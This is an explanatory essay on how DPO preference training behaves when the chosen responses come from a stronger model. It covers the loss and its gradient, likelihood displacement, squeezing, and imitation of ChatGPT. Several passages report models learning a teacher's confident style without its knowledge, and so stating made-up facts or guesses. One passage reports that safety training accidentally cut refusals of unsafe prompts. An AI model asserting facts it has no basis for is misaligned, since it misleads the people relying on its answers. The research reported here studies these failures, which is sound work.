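# Preference training on responses beyond the model's ability

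## Preference training and what it means for a response to be out of reach

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, show it two responses to the same prompt, and adjust it to favour the better one. In many current datasets, a much stronger model wrote the better response. This is cheap and often works well. But the model being trained learns from text it might never have produced, and it may pick up the length, layout and tone of a good answer without the ability that made the answer good.

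A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one ("learning" may split into "learn" and "-ing"). At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3, a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*,

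$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, m its length in tokens, and y with the subscript <j stands for the tokens before position j. A product of several hundred fractions is tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a token with a probability of 55% contributes about −0.6 nats, and one with 25% about −1.4. Seen in this way, as a probability distribution over responses, the model goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

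Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference training. It trains the model on prompts paired with one good response each, raising the log-probability of that response token by token. The data include no examples of responses to avoid. Zeng and colleagues write that the responses typically come from human experts, but sometimes from a large model such as GPT-4.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In the example from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for developers, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen response forecasts morning cloud, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. The chosen response is more useful, but it is also longer and contains figures the model has no way to get, since the example supplies no weather service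 to consult. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to be specific, to be long-winded, or to make up temperatures.

### Who writes the pairs

The most obvious reason to use a stronger model is that it costs less than paying people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Writing a response takes a person longer than choosing between two, so the cost difference is presumably larger for written responses.

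The quality of the training responses also matters. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The model solved 43% of the test problems after training on the dataset's human-written solutions, and 60% after training on GPT-4's solutions. The experiment used SFT, but a stronger model's responses are attractive for preference pairs for the same reason. The stronger model acts as the teacher and the model being trained is the student.

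Another argument, from coverage, is that a dataset without excellent responses gives little direct evidence of what an excellent response looks like. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem: if a high-quality response never occurs in the comparisons, training leaves its probability unchanged. The theorem treats responses as separate items, but a real network shares its parameters among all of them, so training on one response also shifts the probabilities of others. The result therefore identifies a risk, but may not hold exactly for real networks.

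Methods of making preference pairs differ mainly in who writes the responses and who judges them. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the model, after SFT, writes both responses and a person picks the better one. Lambert counts UltraFeedback as the first prominent dataset to use a strong model as the judge, rating answers from several other models. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the research institute Ai2, extended this method.

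Some developers build preference pairs without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes about 265,000 pairs in which Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct generated every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family generated every rejected one. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 did the same with Qwen 3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. A close variant pairs a stronger model's answer with the student's own. The student can also supply both responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes sampling K responses per prompt, scoring them with a reward model (a model that gives each response a number for its quality), and taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

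Responses sampled from the model in training are on-policy data, and responses from any other source are off-policy. Unwanted length differences get into preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) combined strong-over-weak pairs with pairs judged by GPT. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs of each kind.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) grew out of a more laborious recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). They fit it to preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry assumption, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

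$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy for this goal has a known form: the old model's probabilities, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Solved for r, the formula expresses the reward through the policy, as β times the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two responses to one prompt compete, that term cancels. The separate reward model drops out, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

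$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

D is the dataset of pairs, and E is the average over it. The chosen and rejected responses are y_c and y_r. The policy is π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. Δ_c and Δ_r measure, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the chosen and rejected responses. The function σ maps the difference between Δ_c and Δ_r to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as that number approaches 1.

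Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 nats and lowered that of the rejected response by 10. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss is about 0.13, down from 0.69 at the start. With β at 0.5, a total shift of only 4 nats gives the same loss. A high β therefore keeps the policy closer to its old behaviour. OpenAI allows values from 0 to 2 and describes high values as conservative.

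The loss starts at 0.69, the logarithm of 2, for every pair, because the policy and reference model are then identical and Δ_c and Δ_r are both zero. This holds even when the chosen response is extremely improbable under the reference model. The loss also doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as an advantage, since it lets developers use another model's responses. Rafailov and colleagues, however, preferred pairs sampled from the reference model. When the model behind a dataset was unavailable, they advised a round of SFT on the chosen responses first, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data. Because the loss depends only on the gap between Δ_c and Δ_r, it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

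### Three kinds of distance

One intuitive definition of an out-of-reach response is one whose probability is close to zero. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO to reduce hallucination in models that take images as input, similarly counts a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small constant.

A response's total probability can't show whether it is out of the model's reach, because any threshold high enough to count as a non-trivial probability would exclude the model's own ordinary output. A 200-token response that the model has just written, at a typical −0.6 nats per token, has a log-probability of −120, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵². A teacher's text of the same length at −1.4 nats per token has a log-probability of −280, or a probability of about 10⁻¹²². Both probabilities are effectively zero, and only the difference between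 them is informative. The comparison therefore has to be with the model's own samples for the same prompt, and per token, because total log-probability falls with length whatever the content.

Differences of about this size occur in practice. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) report the average log-probability that the student Qwen-2.5-7B assigns to mathematical reasoning from each of six teachers. The averages range from −0.55 to −1.36 nats per token. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 prompts, every starting policy gave its own samples higher probability than the off-policy responses.

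A response may have a lower per-token log-probability than the model's own samples only because its wording is unfamiliar. A model that solves an equation in three terse lines may be able to do every step of a teacher's chatty twelve-line solution, yet would almost never write it. The gap in log-probability measures this unfamiliarity, not inability. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, and corrects it for the student's uncertainty at that position, since an unexpected token means less where many continuations were plausible. Yang and colleagues also consider the token's rank, because a token with a low probability can still be the model's second most likely.

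Text by a stronger author is also not necessarily harder for a model to predict. Ren and colleagues found that answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were easier for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B to predict than answers by people. The most predictable text is not always the best to learn from. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 52.0% on four maths benchmarks after SFT on texts with a surprisal of 0.65, compared with 47.6% at 0.55 and 42.7% at 1.36. Different teachers wrote these texts, so they differed in more than surprisal.

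A response may also be better than anything the model produces in a reasonable number of tries, even though each step in it is within the model's ability. To test for this, one draws n samples from the model, scores them and the teacher's response with a reward model, and checks where the teacher's response ranks. If it outscores all of 64 samples, it is above the model's best of 64, though a response of the same quality as the samples would also rank first by luck about once in 65 times. The test's weak point is the reward model. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 favour long responses and responses that resemble their own when they act as judges. A reward model fitted to such judgements can learn the same bias, and may then rank the teacher's response first because of its wording.

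Missing knowledge or skill is the most serious case, and average log-probability can fail to reveal it. For example, a 200-token answer in the model's own style might depend on one name the model does not know. If the other 199 tokens each have a log-probability of −0.6 and the name has −12, the average is −0.66, close to that of an ordinary sample. The San Francisco temperatures raise the same problem, because the text is fluent but includes a fact the model lacks.

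Where answers are checkable, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 samples per problem. A model that is right 4 times in 256 has an estimated pass@1 of 1.6% and a pass@64 of about 69%. It is unreliable, but the answer is within its range.

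Failing every sampled attempt does not prove that a model's success rate is zero. If a model fails all 64 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate with 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^64 = 0.05, or about 4.6%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. Successes can also mislead. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that any nonzero chance of hitting the right answer drives pass@k towards 1 as k grows, so a high score on problems with short numerical answers may reflect lucky guesses.

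A model may also encode the right answer to a factual question without ever producing it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) classes a fact as unknown to a model when sampling never yields the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report results suggesting that this criterion classes too many facts as unknown. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. But for 9% of the questions, a simple classifier working on the model's internal activations scored a right answer that the model had never produced above every wrong one.

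Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. The first token gives information about the answer, so a corrected error may not have been a failure of recall, but the models also solved most of these questions when they reasoned before answering. When a model knows a fact but fails to recall it, training only needs to make the answer easier to produce. When the model doesn't know the fact, the same preference pair may teach it to assert things it has no basis for.

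A teacher's response often differs from the student's in wording, quality and knowledge all at once, which makes a plain comparison of strong and weak teachers hard to interpret. Researchers on distillation (training one model on another's output) have found a capacity gap, in which a student learns less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately stronger one, but that finding alone does not identify which difference is responsible. Unfamiliar wording might require only some extra training, or it might be all that the student learns. Quality above the student's best sample is presumably the reason for using a teacher. An experiment has to vary the source of the supervision and measure the result to determine which of these differences does harm, and when.

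## What the training loss does with a chosen response the model would not write

Every pair enters DPO with the same loss of 0.69, however improbable its chosen response is. What training then does with the pair follows from the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with a small change in each of the model's parameters. Write m for the expression inside σ, and call it the margin: m = β(Δ_c − Δ_r). The loss of one pair is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out when one differentiates m, which leaves

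$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_c - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_r\big],$$

where ℓ_c and ℓ_r are the log-probabilities that the policy gives the chosen and rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues derived this formula when they introduced the method. Because training moves the parameters against the gradient, the chosen-response term raises the log-probability of the chosen response token by token, as SFT would, and the rejected-response term lowers that of the rejected response in the same way. The factor σ(−m) weights both terms. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, so a pair has less influence as training separates its two responses.

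For long responses, a small change per token is enough to bring the weight close to zero. Suppose β = 0.1, both responses are 300 tokens long, and training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.083 nats, which takes a token from 55% to about 60%, and lowers that of every rejected token by the same amount. Each response's log-probability then moves by about 25 nats, the margin is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.0067. The weight on this pair is now about a seventy-fifth of its original value. If the chosen response came from a teacher, and the student initially gave the teacher's text a log-probability 0.8 nats per token lower than its own, training has closed about a tenth of that gap.

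The shift also need not be spread evenly across tokens. Ten tokens that gain 2.5 nats each also add up to 25, and 2.5 nats takes a token from 5% to about 61%. If those ten are an opening phrase, a heading and some bullet marks, a slight change of style nearly completes the training on this pair, and the model may have learned nothing about the content. Training also favors surface features because they recur. Thousands of pairs raise the probability of a teacher's habitual opening, while the facts and arguments differ from prompt to prompt.

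A low loss also doesn't mean that the model is now more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO orders responses by the ratio of policy to reference probability, so it can rank the chosen response higher even when the policy gives the rejected one a higher probability. In the example, if the rejected response is the student's own at −0.6 nats per token and the chosen one is the teacher's at −1.4, the rejected response's log-probability starts 240 nats higher. When the loss has fallen to 0.0067, it is still 190 nats higher, which makes the rejected response about 10⁸² times as likely.

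### Does the gradient vanish for improbable responses?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, argue that a model trained with DPO cannot learn from a chosen response that the reference model would never produce. They reason that as the reference probability of the chosen response goes to zero, the ratio of policy to reference probability goes to infinity, so the margin does too, and the weight on the update goes to zero. The update would then disappear for the responses the model could learn the most from.

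The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so a less probable response begins with a smaller numerator in the ratio as well as the smaller denominator that the argument relies on. When training begins, the ratio is 1 and the weight is one half, whether the response has a probability of 10⁻¹²² or 10⁻⁵². The term in brackets doesn't vanish either. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.999 for a token at 0.1%. At the start, then, an improbable chosen response receives a stronger push than a probable one.

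The gradient does fade later, for a different reason. Suppose training raises the probability of the teacher's 200-token response from 10⁻¹²² to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ while the rejected response's probability stays the same. The gain is 51 nats, which at β = 0.1 gives a margin of about 5 and a gradient weight close to zero, yet the response is still extremely improbable. DPO's loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values, so the gradient can nearly vanish long before the model is likely to write anything like the chosen response.

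Zhang and colleagues' claim about the KL-regularized optimum, the ideal policy from which the DPO loss is derived, is better supported. (Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence measures drift from the reference model.) That policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero for any finite reward. A softmax gives every token some probability, so exact zeros don't arise in ordinary language models, but a very low probability still takes a large reward to overcome. For the teacher's response at −280 nats to become as probable as the student's own at −120, its r/β must be 160 higher, which at β = 0.1 is a reward advantage of 16. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a judge would then pick the student's response about once in nine million comparisons. Real judgements are far less consistent than that, so an optimum fitted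 to them would stay close to what the reference model already writes.

A fixed dataset with one label per pair does not impose this limit. If the model is flexible enough, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any finite margin, so the result depends on when the developers stop training. The argument from coverage needs a similar qualification, because training can stop raising the probability of an excellent response in the data before the model produces such responses.

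### Where the freed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the rejected response loses must go somewhere. A student has three possible answers to a question. Its usual answer has a probability of 90%, all other answers together have 9.9%, and the teacher's answer has 0.1%. The preference pair marks the teacher's answer as chosen and the usual one as rejected. In this simple case the DPO gradient raises the logit of the chosen answer, lowers that of the rejected answer by the same amount, and leaves the rest alone. Moving the two labelled logits by 2 each gives:

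| Answer | Before | Weight after the shift | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (rejected) | 90% | 0.900 × e⁻² = 0.122 | 53% |
| All others (no label) | 9.9% | 0.099 | 43% |
| Teacher's (chosen) | 0.1% | 0.001 × e² = 0.007 | 3% |

The teacher's answer has become 32 times as probable. But about 34 of the 37 percentage points that the usual answer lost went to answers that nobody labelled, because those answers had more probability to begin with than the teacher's answer. The unlabelled answers may be better or worse than the usual one.

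With enough training, the teacher's answer becomes the most likely one in this example. If its logit rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, its probability reaches 59%. At β = 0.1 the margin would then be only 1, so the gradient would still be strong. In a response of several hundred tokens, the margin sums over all the tokens, so training can nearly stop when the logits at each token have moved far less.

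In the example, unlike in a real model, the chosen answer also can't lose probability, because no other logit rises by more than its own. It could lose probability only if the logits were linked, as they are in a network that computes all of them from the same parameters.

### Likelihood displacement

Several groups had noticed likelihood displacement by 2024. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed it in a very small experiment. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, with one-token answers such as Yes, No or Never. After SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The probability of the chosen token fell in every setting, and the largest drop ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across settings.

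The lost probability often went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case. When the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, it could go to a token with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and that of "Yes" rose. The training used a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither conflicting examples nor response length can have caused the drop.

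Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the network. A model summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector, and each token z has a vector W_z of its own. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. For a one-token pair, a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction W_c − W_r, so the logit of every token z changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle.$$

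If No and Never have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with No, and other tokens can lie further along it than No does.

For longer responses the hidden vectors matter as well. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen response, and H_r the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

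$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, drawn from five points in the range of scores. The higher the scores in a set, the further the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other had no such predictive value.

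Displacement was most harmful in a safety experiment. The researchers sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from the model itself, labelled refusals as better, and ran DPO. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, even though the training was meant only to increase refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and the probability that refusals lost went to compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals instead.

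The model had written these responses itself, so they were within its ability. When the same researchers used pairs written by a variety of other models and labelled by people, the chosen responses became more probable and refusals did not fall. So training on text the model did not write does not by itself cause displacement. A teacher's answer paired with a very different answer by the student should have a low CHES score, especially since the chosen response tends to be the longer one in low-scoring pairs. Training on such pairs should therefore make the teacher's text more probable.

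### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied the other half of the gradient, which pushes down the rejected response. At each position in that response, the push lowers the rejected token's logit and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. If the leading token has a probability of 90%, another has 5%, and the rejected token has 0.1%, the leading token's logit rises by 0.9 per unit of step size and the 5% token's by 0.05. The softmax then subtracts about 0.81 from every log-probability so that the probabilities still sum to one. As a result, the leading token's log-probability rises slightly and every other token's falls, including those of plausible tokens that nobody rejected.

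Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the rejected option always loses probability and that, among the other options, the one that was most probable before the update always gains. The effect is worst when the rejected option was already improbable. If the rejected token is the leading one at 90%, every other token gains in the same calculation. In the three-answer example, the upward push on the chosen answer cancelled the squeezing exactly because both pushes acted on the same set of logits. But two long responses soon diverge, and the pushes then act at different positions, after different preceding text.

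The experiments used 5,000 pairs each from Anthropic-HH, a set of human preference judgements, and UltraFeedback, with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to other questions and strings of random words. Nearly all of these became less probable during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen responses. Summed over each response, these log-probabilities rose on average from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves only from −130 to −90. DPO had shifted probability towards the tokens the model already favoured, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this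 is one reason models start repeating phrases after long training.

The weight in the DPO gradient does little to prevent squeezing, because it depends on probability ratios rather than absolute probabilities. Even a rejected response that the model was already very unlikely to write starts training with a weight of one half. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the same analysis to models that take images as input, similarly attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds implausible, and to the fact that nothing limits how much they contribute to the gradient.

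Squeezing thus depends mainly on who wrote the rejected response. When two outside models supply the pair, both responses may be improbable for the student, and training against the rejected one does harm. When the student writes the rejected response, training pushes it away from something it actually does. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of this second case, in which the teacher's responses stay fixed and the current student keeps supplying new rejected ones. They prove that for small β the DPO gradient is then approximately the SFT gradient on the teacher's responses, plus a pull towards the reference model. At the start all weights are equal, and because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, the rejected responses cancel out on average and only the imitation of the teacher remains. Such pairs avoid squeezing, but training on them is close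 to plain copying.

### Measurements from 2026

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the measurement with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. Under standard DPO, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 nats and that of chosen responses fell by 11.90. The gap between them grew by 14.45 nats, so the training was a success if judged by the gap alone. The log-probability of the model's top-ranked tokens rose by 5.85 nats, and that of unrelated responses fell by more than 24.

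Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's Δ_r by a gate between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 as the response becomes improbable. In one version the gate depends on the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 0.5 when the mean is 10%, close to 1 at 20% and close to 0 at 2%. With the gate, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.2 nats instead of falling by 11.9, and the gap still grew by 8.5. Part of the gain arises because a gated pair reaches a large margin later, so its weight stays high for longer and training keeps raising the chosen response's probability.

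The size of the problem varied widely between models. On Anthropic-HH, the log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 6.24 nats with Qwen1.5-7B and 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, while on UltraFeedback it rose by 1.13 with LLaMA-7B. A finding from one model and dataset may therefore not carry over to another. Ren and Sutherland had proposed starting with a round of SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable. In their tests, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time after four epochs of DPO. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, the same treatment reduced the damage to unrelated responses but did not change the 12.2-nat fall in chosen responses. The evidence that gating improves the answers themselves is thin, with win rates between 52% and 69% on 30 prompts. Other researchers changed the objective so that it determines whether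 each likelihood rises or falls.

A model wrote many of the responses in these experiments, but machine-written text does not explain the fall, which also occurs with human answers. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used questions from Reddit and StackExchange that people had answered several times and voted on. They ran DPO on 18,013 and 41,238 pairs of these answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one set of runs, they first trained the models on the human answers with SFT. DPO then raised the per-token probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones in all four combinations of model and dataset, but held-out human answers became less probable than before DPO. The pattern was much the same when they started from the unmodified models.

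Part of this fall is intended, because the held-out answers included unpopular ones, which preference training is meant to make less likely. A separate experiment suggests that favoring some answers over others also lowers the probability of held-out answers, regardless of which answers are favored in training. Yuan and colleagues trained on the same human answers by weighted SFT, with more weight on the popular ones, and held-out human answers lost probability compared with equal weights. They then shuffled the weights at random among the answers to each question forty times, and held-out answers again lost probability every time.

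Falling likelihood didn't always mean that the models wrote less like people. Yuan and colleagues also sampled new answers and measured their distance from human ones with a text-embedding model. After the initial SFT, DPO moved the samples away from human answers in all four combinations. When DPO started from the unmodified models, it moved them closer in three of the four, even though the probability of specific human answers mostly fell. Claims about the log-probability of a given text and about the character of a model's writing therefore need separate evidence.

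### The reward implied by two authors

If a model could fit the preference data perfectly, the result would depend only on who writes which side. For a given prompt, let π_w be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and π_l the distribution of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that, if the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

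The result follows from treating DPO as the task of guessing which of two responses, y and y′, was the chosen one. The odds in favour of y are π_w(y)π_l(y′) to π_w(y′)π_l(y). The loss is smallest when σ(m) equals the probability implied by these odds for every pair, which requires β log(π/π_ref) to equal log(π_w/π_l) up to a constant. Solving for π gives the formula. This derivation does not require assuming a true reward behind the preferences.

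In the loss's optimum, log(π_w/π_l) takes the place that the reward has in the KL-regularized optimum. When people choose between two samples from the same model, this quantity reflects their taste. When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, it is the log-odds that the first model, rather than the second, wrote a given text. The implied reward is then the output of an ideal classifier that tells the two models apart. It is natural to assume independence here, since the two models answer without seeing each other's text. Experiments with GPT-4o's safety answers address how easily a classifier can tell which model wrote each response in real pairs.

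Such a reward counts quality only to the extent that quality identifies which model wrote the response. Suppose the stronger model is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 40%. A right answer then adds log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 to the reward and a wrong one adds log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, a difference of 1.79. Suppose also that the stronger model opens 60% of its answers with a certain phrase and the weaker one 3%, regardless of whether the answer is right. Using the phrase adds 3.00 and omitting it adds −0.89, a difference of 3.89, which is more than twice the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

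The exponent 1/β magnifies such differences. If β = 1 and the reference model generates the rejected responses, π_ref cancels and the optimum is the teacher's own distribution. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so the optimum exaggerates whatever distinguishes the teacher from the reference model. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a network of limited ability might never reach it. But the gradient pushes toward it from the first step, and a student that can't solve the problems can still lower its loss by copying the phrase.

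## Imitating ChatGPT: copied style and facts the student does not know

The worry that a student copies phrases without the ability behind them goes back to 2023, when developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and some claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitations. They used SFT to train GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had shared online.

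About 70 crowd workers compared answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model without knowing which was which, and they rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on more imitation data barely raised the ratings, and the imitations did no better than the models they started from on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

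The imitation model copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% rate when ChatGPT itself answered a second time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of the imitation model's. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout.

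Some of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to format, since the benchmark requires an exact match and a chatty answer can be marked wrong even if it is correct. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of the benchmark, the model scored 27. So few pairs are unlikely to have contained many of the test answers, and more likely taught the model to state briefly what it already knew.

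That fits Gudibande and colleagues' own explanation that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, which uses about a thousand times as much text as the imitation data, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They also warned, citing a 2023 talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, that answers from a better-informed model may train the student to guess.

Their general conclusion about imitation no longer holds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that after SFT on 800,000 samples from a reasoning model, even a student with 1.5 billion parameters beat non-reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks. A written-out chain of reasoning contains steps that a student can learn to repeat on other problems. The earlier conclusion has held up better for bare facts, which contain no such steps. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that students distilled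 in this way lost accuracy, on average, on two sets of factual questions.

### What a student can learn from a fact it lacks

Suppose a training biography gives the birth year of someone the student has no information about. The teacher may have learned the year in pre-training or looked it up, but the text contains only the year. Before training, the student declines to name a year 90% of the time and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over 60 plausible years. The surprisal of the correct year is then 2.3 nats for the hedging (ln 10) plus 4.1 nats for the guessing (ln 60).

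Training can remove the 2.3 nats for all unknown people at once by making the model name a year whenever it writes a biography. The 4.1 nats disappear only if the model memorizes each person's year, and memorizing one doesn't help with the next. Only the habit of confidently naming a year carries over to new people.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result a "blind guess", meaning the response that minimizes the average loss over all unfamiliar examples, whatever the question. They tested this by finetuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to the familiar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the right answers to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, even when the right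 answer was A or D.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The less familiar a test question was, the more often the trained model gave that reply. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training questions, the rate of "I don't know" replies no longer depended on familiarity. Thus it is the labels on unfamiliar training examples that shape a model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions.

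The same guessing occurs in reward models, which matters because they often label preference pairs. Kang and colleagues built two reward models from Llama 2 7B. They trained the first on scored answers from GPT-3.5 and the second on scored answers from Llama 2 7B itself. The first was trained to give high scores to facts it could not check, and it overrated unfamiliar claims. After reinforcement learning, 53% of the facts in the policy's biographies were true with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

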